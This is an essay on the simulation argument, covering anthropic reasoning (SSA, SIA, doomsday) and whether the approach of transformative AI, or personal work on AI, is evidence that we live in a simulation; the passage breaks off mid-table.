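# The approach of transformative AI as evidence that we are simulated

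## The simulation argument and the expected arrival of transformative AI

The simulation argument, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003, concerns how likely it is that humans live in a computer simulation. Some later writers think that future AIs would have particular reason to simulate the years just before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. If they are right, people who find themselves in those years have more reason than others to suspect that they are simulated.

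Whether they are right depends on probability theory, on guesses about what a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task) would choose to simulate, and on whether transformative AI is close.

### Bostrom's three alternatives

Bostrom starts from the computing power of a technologically mature civilisation, which he calls "posthuman". On present physics such a civilisation could run a vast number of simulations containing conscious people, none of whom could tell that they were in one. It would not have to compute every atom. As Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, points out, the program needs to fill in only what the people inside happen to look at or measure. He concludes that at least one of three things is true:

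1. Civilisations like ours almost always die out before they reach that stage.
2. Civilisations that do reach it almost never run many simulations of their own history, or of variations on it.
3. We almost certainly live in a simulation.

Some made-up numbers show why the wording is so extreme. Suppose that one civilisation in a hundred matures, that one in a hundred of those runs simulations, and that each of these simulates a million full histories. Out of 10,000 civilisations, one then produces a million simulated histories, or a hundred for every original. A person with no other evidence should be 99% confident of being simulated. To avoid the third alternative, one of the first two fractions has to be tiny, so ordinary pessimism about survival, or about anybody's interest in simulating, is not enough.

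A common objection is that the simulations lie in the future, so we may have come first. Bostrom answers that we should count everyone who ever lives with experiences like ours. None of these people can tell which generation they belong to, and if they all guess that they came first, nearly all of them will be wrong.

Another objection is that our evidence about computers comes from a world that may be simulated. His answer is that if we are not simulated, the evidence stands, and if we are, the third alternative is true anyway. This preserves the three-way conclusion but helps much less in working out what the simulators are like. A simulated person has only indirect evidence about them, and most of the arguments about AI depend on some view of their motives.

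The simulation *hypothesis* is the third alternative alone. One can accept the argument and reject the hypothesis, by thinking that civilisations nearly always perish or nearly always abstain. Bostrom himself gives the hypothesis a "substantial probability", declines to name a number, and thinks that the evidence for or against any of the three is not very strong. Evidence against one alternative does raise the others, though. If humanity came close to technological maturity with no clear peril in sight, the first alternative would lose ground to the second and third. (Takeover by an AI is a more awkward case, since the AI might go on to run simulations itself.)

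### Counting observers

Imagine ten identical rooms with one sleeper in each. One room is real and nine are simulated, and nothing inside a room shows which kind it is. A person who wakes in one of them and knows the set-up should be 90% confident of being simulated, and few people dispute this.

A difficulty arises when the number of rooms is uncertain. Suppose a fair coin toss decided it, so that only the real room exists if the coin landed heads, and all ten exist if it landed tails. Philosophers have two main rules for such cases, and the two give different answers here.

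The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is the rule that one should reason as if one were drawn at random from all actual observers in a chosen reference class. If the class is people who wake in these rooms, then waking in a room was certain whichever way the coin fell, so it gives no information about the coin. The probability of tails stays at 50%, and the probability of being simulated is nine tenths of that, or 45%.

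Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), one's existence favours hypotheses in proportion to how many observers in one's situation they contain. Tails contains ten such observers and heads contains one, so tails becomes ten times as likely as heads, and the chance of being simulated is 82%.

The choice of reference class can matter as much as the choice of rule. Suppose there are also ninety people in the corridor outside, however the coin lands, and the reference class includes them. The fraction of people who are in a room is then one in 91 on heads and ten in 100 on tails. Waking in a room is now good evidence for tails, and SSA gives almost the same answer as SIA.

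| Rule | Chance of tails | Chance of being simulated |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, counting only people in rooms | 50% | 45% |
| SSA, counting the corridor as well | 90% | 81% |
| SIA | 91% | 82% |

The 45% is similar to a published estimate by Kipping (2020), whose *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* puts the probability that we are simulated at just under one half. Kipping merges Bostrom's first two alternatives into one hypothesis, that nobody ever runs such simulations. He gives this hypothesis and the hypothesis that somebody does run them equal prior probability, and treats our existence as certain under both. Adding more simulations then raises the probability that we are simulated towards 50% but never above it, just as adding rooms would in the coin example.

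The result depends heavily on those choices, and mostly on the starting odds. Anyone who accepts SIA will reject the step that treats our existence as equally expected on both hypotheses. Someone who spread belief evenly over Bostrom's three alternatives, instead of Kipping's two, would end up with a probability near one third.

Kipping's paper is more useful as an example of how evidence should change those odds. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable an observation is on one hypothesis than on another, and multiplying the prior odds by this factor gives the updated odds. Kipping's observation is that humanity has not yet produced any simulated civilisations. If nobody ever runs such simulations, that observation is certain. If they are common, and nested many layers deep, its probability is (λ − 1)/λ, where λ is the number of simulations that each simulating civilisation runs.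 With λ at 1,000, the Bayes factor is 0.999, so the observation barely changes the odds. If humanity did begin to run such simulations, that would rule out the hypothesis that nobody does, and on Kipping's account the odds would shift heavily towards our being simulated.

### The added claim about timing

Now suppose every room has a clock. The person in the real room is equally likely to wake at any hour of the day, but the simulators care about the last hour before midnight and wake half of their sleepers then. Someone wakes and sees that it is 11.20 at night. The chance of waking in that last hour is 1 in 2 in a simulated room and 1 in 24 in the real one, so the Bayes factor in favour of simulation is 12. With nine simulated rooms to one real one, the odds of being in a simulation rise from 9:1 to 108:1. A more sceptical person, who began by giving simulation a probability of only 10%,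 would move to about 57%.

Midnight stands for the arrival of transformative AI. The claim is that simulated experience is concentrated in the years just before it, so being alive in those years is itself evidence that we are simulated. The numbers in the example are invented, and real ones are much harder to find, but the example shows that the claim depends on this concentration. If the simulators spread their sleepers evenly around the clock, the Bayes factor is exactly one, and the time is not evidence that a sleeper is simulated.

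Bostrom's three alternatives give a person in 2026 no more reason to suspect they are simulated than a person in 1326, so anyone who claims that simulations cluster around our period needs to explain why simulators would favour it. In a well-known proposal from a 2012 talk, the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn suggested that superintelligences would be looking for one another. Bostrom raises a similar idea about individuals, that simulators might take more interest in outstanding people than in average ones, but he calls the epistemology of such reasoning "murky".

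The implications also depend on the kind of simulation. An *ancestor simulation* recreates the simulators' own past. If we are in one, then an original humanity once existed, lived through something close to our history, and advanced far enough for its descendants or its AIs to run the simulation. An *exploratory simulation* models a possible civilisation to learn what sort of AIs such civilisations produce. It doesn't require an original, so there may never have been a real Earth, and the simulators may have nothing in common with the people they simulate.

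The kind of simulation we are in would affect what we can infer about whether humanity survives the arrival of AI. Being in an ancestor simulation would be some evidence that a civilisation very like ours, or at least an AI it built, lasted long enough to simulate its past. Being in an exploratory simulation would be evidence only that someone wanted to know how civilisations like ours turn out. The difference also matters for decisions, because a simulated person who reasons just as an original person did may have some reason to choose for both of them, but has no such reason if there was no original.

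Bostrom's 2003 paper considers only ancestor simulations. He grants in the FAQ that simulators might create many people very unlike their own ancestors, in very different worlds, but says that the method is more solid for ancestor simulations. In those, the simulated people and the originals have much the same experiences, as the sleepers in the ten rooms do. It is less clear that one may treat oneself as a random draw from a collection of very different minds. The probability argument is therefore weaker for exploratory simulations, though simulators may have more reason to run them, since a superintelligence with good records of its own past could still be ignorant of everyone else's.

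The line between the two kinds is not perfectly sharp, because Bostrom's second alternative covers simulations of one's history "or variations thereof", and a variation can differ greatly from the original. Neither kind specifies who runs the simulation. For example, LessWrong's list of forum posts under *Simulation Hypothesis* includes one from April 2025 titled "Our Reality: A Simulation Run by a Paperclip Maximizer". A paperclip maximizer is the stock example of a powerful AI with a worthless goal.

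### How close transformative AI appears to be

As of late 2026, many informed forecasters think transformative AI is a few years away. If it were centuries off, none of this would concern people alive today.

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It predicted that superhuman AI would within a decade have an impact "exceeding that of the Industrial Revolution", which meets the definition of transformative AI given above. The group has since revised its dates more than once. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that early in 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid 2028.

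The larger change came on 10 November. The evaluation group METR had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and had guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows progress. Roughly, this means AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Their methods give dates for the superhuman researcher ranging from February 2027 to the middle of 2028.

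The founders of Google DeepMind use a different standard, artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes Legg's "minimal AGI" as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI, which could also do things like devise new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later. In September 2026, Legg still gave his older estimate of a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

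Demis Hassabis defines AGI more strictly, as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He suggests testing for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. Even so, he now expects AGI in two to three years, down from three to five earlier in 2026, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Kanchwala sensibly adds that people can agree on a number and still be wrong.

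In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, both said that AGI had arrived, though the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither offered a definition or a test. Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world, so even if they are right that AGI exists, the transition may still lie ahead.

The recent record favours taking these dates seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected too little, while company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. But a forecast that can shift this much in three months is not a firm basis for an argument. In August, the speed-up that the AI Futures Project now infers had a probability below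 4% in even its most aggressive model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the project's update but still puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. He also complains, with reason, that people who quote dates are often predicting different events.

A year or two either way may not matter to the simulation question. If simulators care about the last fifty years before transformative AI, it makes no difference whether it arrives in 2027 or 2035, but if they care about the last few months, the exact date is crucial. A long delay, whether from a technical barrier or an agreement to pause, would seriously weaken the argument that we are simulated.

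The observation that we live just before transformative AI is therefore only as secure as the forecast behind it, and the calculation has to include that uncertainty. The sceptic who started at 10% reached 57% on reading the clock. If the clock face is blurred and the sceptic is only 60% sure that it shows the last hour, the answer falls to about 36%, because there is a 40% chance that it shows an earlier hour, which would count slightly against a simulation.

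The first questions are whether living just before transformative AI is evidence of being simulated, how large the Bayes factor might be, and whether working on AI adds to the evidence. The next are why a superintelligence would search for others by running many pre-AI histories, and what it could learn about foreign AIs by simulating the civilisations that build them. If we are in such a simulation, what does that imply about how AI transitions end, when would the simulation stop, and could anyone inside notice anything first? The practical questions are whether simulated and original people in effect make their decisions together, whether humanity could influence an AI by promising to simulate it later, and whether any of this should change the strategy of people making decisions about AI now.

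## Is living just before transformative AI evidence of being simulated?

In the clock example, the person in the real room was equally likely to wake at any hour of the day. Similarly, under SSA with everyone in the reference class, each of us is equally likely to be anyone who ever lives. Being alive now is then surprising if only a tiny share of all people live now, but much less surprising if simulators have filled the period with extra people.

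The evidence comes from living in this period, so all eight billion people alive today have it equally. Whether people who work on AI have more evidence is a separate question.

### Three possible worlds

About 120 billion people have lived so far, including the 8 billion alive now. Suppose one of three things is true. The numbers from here on are illustrative.

In the first world, nobody runs simulations, humanity survives, and another 10¹⁵ people (a million billion) are still to come. That number seems reasonable, since the philosopher MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, gets ten times as many from a billion more years on Earth with only a billion people per century. With 10¹⁵ people still to come, the chance of being one of the 8 billion alive now is about 8 in a million.

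In the second world, nobody runs simulations and humanity dies out soon. The 8 billion are a fifteenth of everyone who ever lives, so the chance of being one of them is about 0.067.

In the third world, humanity has the same long future, but somebody there runs so many simulations of our period that half of all observers are simulated people who find themselves in it. That takes 10¹⁵ simulated people, or 125,000 for each person alive today. The chance of finding oneself in this period is therefore 0.5.

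The Bayes factors are the ratios of these chances. The date favours the simulated world over the long unsimulated future by a factor of 0.5 / 0.000008 = 62,500, but over the short future by a factor of only 0.5 / 0.067 ≈ 7.5.

The conclusion still depends on one's prior probabilities. Someone who starts with 60% on the long future, 30% on the short one and 10% on the simulated world ends with 71% on the simulated world, 29% on the short future and less than 0.01% on the long unsimulated future. A more sceptical person, who starts with 1% on the simulated world and 30% on the short future, ends with 20% and 80% respectively. For the sceptic, the date mainly makes early extinction look likely.

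Quoting the 62,500 alone is misleading, because a long unsimulated future is not the only alternative to simulation. *Simulation Expectation* (Thomas 2024) argues that we are probably simulated, based on the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people among those who live on minor variants of 21st-century Earth. The date is already part of the definition of that group, so taking odds from a calculation like this and multiplying them by 62,500 because we live at such a remarkable time counts the same evidence twice.

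### The doomsday argument

Even without considering simulations, the date also favours the short future over the long one, by about 8,300 to 1. This is the doomsday argument: if humanity had a vast future, we would be among its very earliest members, which is unlikely, so it probably doesn't have one. Anyone who accepts the factor of 62,500 must also accept this one, because both come from dividing by the same 8 in a million.

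Philosophers disagree about which conclusion to prefer. *Why doomsday arguments are better than simulation arguments* argues that people who sympathise with doomsday reasoning should resist Bostrom's conclusions, and that one can make a case against simulation using more robust reference classes than his. On the other side, Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, counts Lewis (2013) among the philosophers who treat the simulation hypothesis as somewhat probable. In the example above, the long future loses probability to both simulation and extinction, and simulation ends up more probable than extinction only if its prior probability was more than about 13% of extinction's.

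Imminent transformative AI makes that harder to achieve. Many people who think it is close also think it might kill everyone, so the belief that makes our period seem worth simulating also raises the starting probability of a short future. An AI that ended humanity might still simulate humanity's last decades, in which case the share of observers who find themselves in our period could be close to one. But this requires an AI with the means and a reason to run the simulations, which extinction alone does not require.

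Narrowing the reference class can avoid both conclusions. If it contains only people who believe that transformative AI is about to arrive, everybody in it has our evidence in all three worlds, so the date is not evidence about which world we are in. Philosophers have not agreed on a rule for choosing the class, which is a serious weakness in any calculation that depends on SSA.

### The same worlds under SIA

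SIA weights each world by the number of observers in our situation, so the rest of the population drops out of the final answer.

| World | All observers | Observers who find themselves in this period | Share of the total (SSA) | Relative weight (SIA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long future, no simulations | 10¹⁵ | 8 billion | 0.000008 | 1 |
| Short future, no simulations | 120 billion | 8 billion | 0.067 | 1 |
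| Long future, many simulations | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 0.5 | 125,000 |

Under SIA, the evidence favors neither unsimulated world over the other, so the doomsday argument disappears. SIA initially favors the long future by about 8,300 to 1, because it contains that many times more people, but learning the date exactly cancels this advantage. The evidence favors the simulated world over each of the others by 125,000 to 1. The person who started with a 10% credence in the simulated world ends above 99.9%, and even someone who started at one in a million ends at 11%.

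SIA leaves the date's Bayes factors unchanged but changes the odds they multiply. Based on population alone, before we consider the date, SIA favours the simulated world over the long future by 2 to 1 and over the short one by nearly 17,000 to 1. So under SIA, much of the case for simulation can come from the number of simulated people rather than from when we live.

Many people take this as a reason to distrust SIA. In a well-known example from Bostrom, physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between two theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times more observers. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, since the theory with more observers is about a trillion times more likely. Anyone who finds the philosopher's reasoning absurd should also be uneasy about the figure of 125,000.

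SIA also leaves some reason to expect doomsday, because of what it implies about other planets. We see no sign of civilisations spreading between the stars, so something must make it extremely rare for a star to produce one that does. This obstacle is usually called the Great Filter. It could lie behind us, if life or intelligence hardly ever arises, or ahead, if civilisations at our stage nearly always fail. In 2010 the researcher Katja Grace argued that SIA implies it lies ahead. SIA favours worlds in which many planets reach our stage, and if many do but we see none spreading, nearly all of them must fail afterwards.

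Xu, in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, an essay based on interviews with Carl Shulman, shows how strong the effect is. Say that one star in ten billion produces a civilisation that expands, and that we have no idea how to divide this between the chance of reaching our stage and the chance of expanding from there. The chance of reaching our stage might then lie in any of the ten powers of ten between one in ten billion and one. Weighting each possibility by the number of civilisations at our stage puts about 90% of the probability on the highest of the ten. If that is right, no more than one civilisation in a billion gets from where we are to the stars. (The empty sky tempers this a little, since with too many young civilisations about we would expect to have noticed some.)

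Xu replies that this calculation omits simulated people. Suppose an expanding civilisation creates, per galaxy, a trillion times as many simulated observers in our apparent position as there would be natural ones if every young civilisation failed. SIA then favours expansion with simulations over universal failure by a trillion to one. It favours worlds where just enough civilisations succeed to take over most of the available resources, but it doesn't strongly favour either an early or a late filter for unsimulated civilisations.

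This answers anyone who already accepts SIA, and Xu claims no more than that. Xu does not endorse SIA, and prefers an approach that treats such puzzles as questions about what to do. The good news about the filter also depends on the possibility that we are simulated. If we assume that we are *not* simulated, the simulated people no longer count as people we might be, and SIA again predicts that civilisations at our stage nearly always fail.

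### Mistaking an ordinary time for a special one

So far the example has assumed that our period is special. MacAskill (2019), in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, argues that it probably isn't, and uses simulation as part of the case. MacAskill defines the most influential time as the time when someone who cares about the very long run could do the most good with an extra unit of resources. Only one of the centuries a long-lived civilisation might see can be the most influential, so the starting probability that it is ours is very low.

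MacAskill argues in the post that our descendants would probably study the most influential time far more than others, much as historians today write more about the industrial revolution than about fourth-century Indonesia. If we seem to live at such a time, that is evidence that we are in one of their simulations. But MacAskill thinks the case for working on AI safety is much weaker inside a simulation, partly because the future there is more likely to be short. The claim that matters for action is that this is the most influential time and we are not simulated, and seeming to live at such a time should not raise our confidence in that combined claim very much.

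Shulman replied that simulations do not reduce the influence of the people who really live at the decisive time. Suppose those people affect the lives of 10⁶⁰ others and simulators copy them 10⁵⁰ times, while people at a less decisive time affect 10⁵⁵ others and simulators copy them 10⁴² times. Unsimulated people still have nearly all of the influence, so the value of a policy still depends mainly on what it does at the real decisive time. MacAskill answered that people at the most momentous time might be a thousand times more likely to be simulated than people at the twentieth most momentous, without being a thousand times more influential. In that case, the twentieth deserves more attention than it otherwise would. This dispute is about what to do, and it does not undermine the inference from living at an important time to being simulated.

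MacAskill doesn't put much weight on being simulated, and prefers "more banal hypotheses". He explains why in a later paper, using a pack of cards. Any particular jumbled order is extremely unlikely, but seeing one is no reason to doubt that the pack was shuffled. If the cards come out in perfect order, we should suspect that nobody shuffled them, because that explanation is plausible and makes the order likely. He finds the claim that we live at history's turning point "fishy" in the same way, and thinks the obvious explanation is that we have reasoned badly. People notice what is happening around them more than what is remote, and those who want action on a risk are tempted to overrate it. Over two thousand years ago, the Chinese philosopher Li Si called his own time "the one moment in ten thousand ages" when he urged his ruler to unify the world.

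MacAskill's post gives a rough estimate of the chance of such a mistake. If people in one century out of every hundred have had strong-seeming evidence that theirs was the decisive time, the chance of having such evidence by mistake is about 1%. If 1% of the people in the first of the three worlds live at times that wrongly seem decisive to them, the Bayes factor favoring the simulated world over that first world falls from 62,500 to 50.

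The size of that drop is a little misleading. If we are wrong about how much our decisions matter, that would explain why the period *seems* special, but not why we are so early. In a long future, we would still be among the first 120 billion of 10¹⁵ people. One commenter on the post made a similar point and listed three explanations: we are extremely lucky, we are not really early (because we are simulated or the future is short), or early people have no special influence. Under SSA with everyone in the reference class, the third explanation leaves most of the coincidence unexplained. It works much better for someone who never found our early position surprising.

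Toby Ord, another philosopher, objected to MacAskill's starting probability, for which MacAskill had suggested figures like one in 100,000. An event such as extinction, or one group fixing its values in place for ever, can happen only once. If it happens early it can't happen later, so the chance of living at the decisive time should be higher for early generations. Ord used a standard rule for estimating the chance of events that have not happened yet, and measured time in human lives, because about a twentieth of all the people who ever lived are alive now. The result was 5%, or 2.5% on a variant of the rule.

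Ord's figure removes much of the coincidence only because the rule already contains doomsday reasoning. Ord accepted that the rule makes a big future very unlikely. He also conceded that, with time counted in centuries, the rule gives just one chance in 2,001 that the event would not have happened before now. Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, criticises both arguments in MacAskill's paper and ambiguities in its definition of influence.

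In 2019 MacAskill could fairly describe the evidence for an approaching turning point as informal argument. Forecasts in 2026 rest partly on measured progress in AI, so it is harder to believe that we are wrong about powerful AI being close. We could still be wrong about its consequences. Transformative AI might arrive when forecast but turn out to be one great upheaval among many, one that a simulator would have no particular reason to simulate.

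### Whether a simulation has to contain us

A more basic problem with the three worlds is that the calculation described our evidence as "living in this period", when everyone has far more detailed evidence than that. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides simulation arguments into two types by how they treat this detail.

In a Type 1 argument, we add a large number of future simulations to our ordinary picture of the world, then observe that we can't tell which of the people in the picture we are. This works if some of the simulated people have exactly our experiences. But nobody in the far future is likely to know which books were on a particular shelf near you, so no simulation run by our descendants will contain that shelf. On the ordinary picture, only one person ever sees it, and that person is not simulated. The situation is logically the same as if a world government had allowed only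 simulations of squid, in which case people could tell that they weren't simulated by looking at their hands.

This feels like cheating, and Carlsmith agrees. Suppose a scientist is about to press a button that will create nine simulated copies of her present experience, identical except for a few random specks of light in her field of vision. She would be silly to point to her own specks as proof that she is the original.

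A Type 2 argument explains why by starting from what we should have thought before seeing anything. Suppose there is one original Earth and nine simulated ones, and this bookshelf stands on one of the ten. Nothing about the books suggests which, so the ten arrangements are equally probable. When we then see the shelf, we should give at most a 10% probability to being on the original Earth, because our ordinary picture of the world is one of ten that contain what we see, and we are simulated in the other nine.

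The AI version of the argument needs Type 2. An ancestor simulation would get many details wrong, and an exploratory simulation would not be designed to copy us. If we are original, it is quite likely that no simulated person has our observations, so the argument can't be that our copies outnumber us. It has to be that a civilisation with our exact history was about as likely to arise in any one simulation as on an unsimulated planet. The three-world calculation relied on this unstated assumption when it used only the date.

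For ancestor simulations the assumption is fairly safe, because a good reconstruction of the 2020s should resemble the original in every relevant way. For exploratory simulations we have to compare a world where humans build an AI that simulates aliens with one where aliens build an AI that simulates humans, and the prior probability of each is hard to estimate. Modest errors may not matter much. If each arrangement with us inside a simulation were a tenth as probable as the one with us outside, and there were a thousand simulated civilisations, the odds would still be 100 to 1 that we are simulated.

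Carlsmith worries that Type 2 reasoning lets the number of simulated observers outweigh almost all other evidence. In one possible world, all the science suggests that simulating minds would take far too many resources, the government has banned it for ever, and an asteroid is about to hit. In another, a vast civilisation is running a billion billion simulations of people who see exactly that evidence. Unless the second world started out a billion billion times less probable, Type 2 reasoning favours it, and hardly any evidence could persuade us that we are not simulated. We can avoid this result by applying Type 2 reasoning only to worlds with equal numbers of observers. We can then conclude only that if many simulated civilisations resemble ours, we are probably in one of them. To find out whether there are many, we have to ask what superintelligences would want to simulate.

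Thomas tries to get further by assuming that we are not simulated. What we know about computers is then true of the real world, and we can use it to estimate how many simulations our descendants might run. If there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that they simulate 125,000 people for every person alive today, the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is still 125. Thomas proves that the odds of our being simulated are at least as high as this expected ratio, provided that nothing else we know is relevant.

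Carlsmith objects to an earlier version of the argument, saying that anyone who accepts this reasoning should revise the one-in-a-thousand figure. We could avoid the conclusion by deciding that an unsimulated humanity will almost certainly never run such simulations. That is probably the more natural response to a proof of something so strange, but it means being nearly certain what our descendants will do because of a philosophical argument.

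### Whether most minds are right about where they are

Grace doubts that we are simulated because a mind takes about as many resources to run inside a simulation as it does in touch with the real world, and Grace sees no clear reason for a future civilisation to devote far more resources to deceived minds than to minds that know where they are. Bostrom points out that simulating the whole of history would take extremely few resources, but so would astronomically many other things, and a civilisation with finite resources will do only a few of them. Grace therefore expects most minds that believe they are at a given place and time to be right, and guesses that they outnumber the mistaken ones by at least a thousand to one. On that view, people who think they live in the 2020s probably do.

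The usual reply is that this argument compares the wrong groups. Suppose 10¹² humans live before simulations become cheap, and their descendants create 10¹⁸ digital minds, of which only one in 10,000 wrongly believes it lives in the early days. That is still 10¹⁴ deceived minds, so 99% of those who believe they live in the early days are mistaken, even though nearly all minds overall are right about when they live. Another reply is that Grace's ratio is an average over all times and places, but simulators may find our period much more interesting than most if we are their ancestors.

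Both replies depend on how the deceived minds are distributed. If Grace's ratio of a thousand real people to each deceived mind holds for a long future of 10¹⁵ people, there are 10¹² deceived minds. If simulators spread these evenly over all of history, each period has one simulated person for every thousand real ones, and we are almost certainly real. If simulators spread them over everyone born up to now, there are about eight for each real person. If simulators put them all in our period, there are 125 for each real person in it.

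Even this last case helps the simulation hypothesis less than one might expect. Only about one observer in a thousand finds themselves in our period, which is roughly 125 times the share in the long unsimulated future but about 1/67 of the share in the short one. Under SSA, the person who started with 60% on the long future, 30% on the short one and 10% on simulation would end with 0.5% on simulation and nearly all the rest on early extinction. Under SIA, the same person would end with 93% on simulation.

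## Does personal involvement in AI add to the evidence?

Everyone alive today has the evidence that comes from living as transformative AI approaches. Some writers think that people who work on AI have a further reason to suspect that they are simulated, because simulators would be more interested in them than in other people.

### One in a hundred million

The forum post *Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI* asks readers to imagine being a soul about to wake up in a randomly chosen human body. The soul knows that its world will at some point produce a superintelligent AI that colonises the universe. It then wakes up as one of the first 1,000 people trying to influence that event. At least 100 billion humans have lived so far, so if nobody is simulated, the chance of this is at most one in 100 million.

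The chance could be far higher if an AI is simulating us to find out what other AIs are like. It would run many versions of history with slightly different conditions, and it could save computing power by rerunning the most consequential thoughts most often. According to the post, these would probably be the thoughts of people who got involved in AI early, because they could change the course of events. The post gives no figure for the chance and describes part of the reasoning as "shaky". If a tenth of all simulated people were among the first 1,000, the Bayes factor in favour of simulation would be ten million.

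Counting moments of experience instead of people makes the coincidence look even greater. Someone who thinks about AI for 20,000 hours of an 80-year life spends about one hour in 35 on it. The chance that a random moment of human experience is one in which a pioneer is thinking about AI is then about one in 3.5 billion.

The figure of one in 100 million partly repeats the evidence from the date. About 8% of those 100 billion people are alive now, so the first 1,000 people to work on the problem are one in 8 million of the people alive today. Anyone who has already counted the date as evidence should therefore use one in 8 million here.

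The chance of being a pioneer if we *are* simulated matters just as much. If every simulation contains all 8 billion people, all equally conscious, then one simulated person in 8 million is a pioneer too, and the Bayes factor is exactly one. Just as the clock was evidence only if simulators favoured the last hour, working on AI is evidence only if they favour people who work on AI. A commenter on *Are we so good to simulate* guesses that perhaps half of the simulations run for science or for trade between AIs would match our "rough location", where the decisive period is close and our decisions seem influential. But that guess is about our general situation, and doesn't establish that simulators would single out the thousand pioneers within it.

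The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, made a personal version of the argument in 2026. Simon Lermen, who disagrees with it, reports that Alexander puts a high probability on our being simulated, connects this to the current situation in AI, and sees only one argument against it, that it is too weird. In another reader's rough summary, the personal part is that Alexander is more closely connected to the arrival of superintelligence than almost anyone in history, and that this is evidence he is in a simulation.

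### Everyone is unusual in some way

One commenter on the original post replied that a man called Alex should not be surprised to find that he is called Alex, because once we take his name as given, its probability is one. Similarly, people interested in AI have usually heard of the simulation argument, and people who have heard of it often take it seriously, so an AI enthusiast who suspects that the world is simulated is no surprise. The commenter added that everybody is special according to their own beliefs, and that believing in Zeus does not make Zeus more likely to be real. Another commenter compared the argument from personal involvement to picking a random number between one and a googolplex, making the same point as MacAskill did with the jumbled pack of cards.

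The reply was that a soul looking at the world before the draw would have no reason to single out a man for being named Alex, but would single out the people about to influence the most important event in history. This is a good reply to the comparison with names, because an improbable fact is evidence for a hypothesis only if the hypothesis makes it less improbable, and nobody supposes that simulators have a special interest in people called Alex.

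The first commenter then pointed out that people in many fields believe they will influence the most important event in history. Nearly everyone who wants to change the world thinks they have a chance of doing so. This objection is harder to answer, because we decide which fact is remarkable after seeing our own lives. A pope, a president or the first person on Mars could each imagine simulators fascinated by that role. To calculate fairly, we have to divide the probability of the simulators' interest among all such roles before looking at our own.

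If simulators did concentrate on AI pioneers, and a tenth of the simulated people in our period were therefore pioneers, the Bayes factor would be 800,000 after allowing for the date. If there is only a one in a thousand chance that simulators would concentrate on AI pioneers rather than on other people, the factor falls to about 800. The chance is probably higher than that, since the simulators may well be AIs themselves. The objection therefore greatly weakens the argument but does not defeat it.

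### Who asks the question

Lermen's objection to Alexander is that the same curiosity and intelligence lead people to read Alexander's blog, to found AI companies or become safety researchers, and to enjoy puzzles about existence. Because of this selection effect, an audience for the argument will include many people close to AI, whether or not anyone is simulated.

Suppose a million living people have seriously asked whether their own position in life is evidence of a simulation, and 100,000 of them work on AI. Then one in ten of the people who ask this question works on AI, so working on AI can't produce a Bayes factor above ten in favor of a simulation.

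That settles the matter if the reference class contains only people who ask. If it contains everyone alive, selection explains why Alexander's readers are so often close to AI, but being one of those readers is still a coincidence. Only one living person in 8,000 is among the million who ask, and simulators who favoured AI researchers would also fill their simulations with people who ask, because AI researchers are more likely to ask. Since one in ten of those who ask works on AI, the chance that a random living person does both is one in 80,000.

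Lermen's point is much stronger against anyone who treats someone else's position as evidence. Even if nobody is simulated, somebody has to be Scott Alexander, and that person may well find it astonishing. When he tells us how astonishing it is, we learn nothing about whether we are simulated. If his position is evidence at all, it is evidence only for him, and he can't pass it on even by telling us every fact he knows. Evidence of this sort deserves some suspicion, though this doesn't prove that the reasoning is wrong.

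### Trump and the janitor

A commenter on *How does AI risk affect the simulation hypothesis* objects that this reasoning treats a person as a soul that could have been placed in any body. A person is the product of a particular body developing in particular circumstances, so an AI researcher could never have turned out to be a medieval farmer. Defenders of SSA would answer that they use the random draw only as a rule for reasoning and don't claim it happened. Even so, this case differs from the ten rooms, because the sleeper could not tell which room she was in, while the AI researcher can tell that she is not a medieval farmer. She still can't tell whether she is the original researcher or a simulated one.

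We can instead count copies, without referring to a soul. Carlsmith does this by comparing Donald Trump with a janitor in Des Moines. If simulators run many full histories of our time, each with one Trump and one janitor, and also run a huge number of extra simulations about Trump, then simulated Trumps far outnumber simulated janitors. But Carlsmith thinks that Trump should be hardly any more confident of being simulated than the janitor is.

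The reason is that both men must first allow for the possibility that something prevents such simulations. They might cost too much, the people in them might not be conscious, or one of Bostrom's first two alternatives might be true. Suppose both men put the probability of any such obstacle at 60%, leaving a 40% chance that the simulations go ahead. If they do, someone with one original and *N* simulated copies has an *N*/(*N* + 1) chance of being a copy. The overall chance of being simulated is 40% of that.

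| Simulated copies of the person | Chance of being simulated |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 20% |
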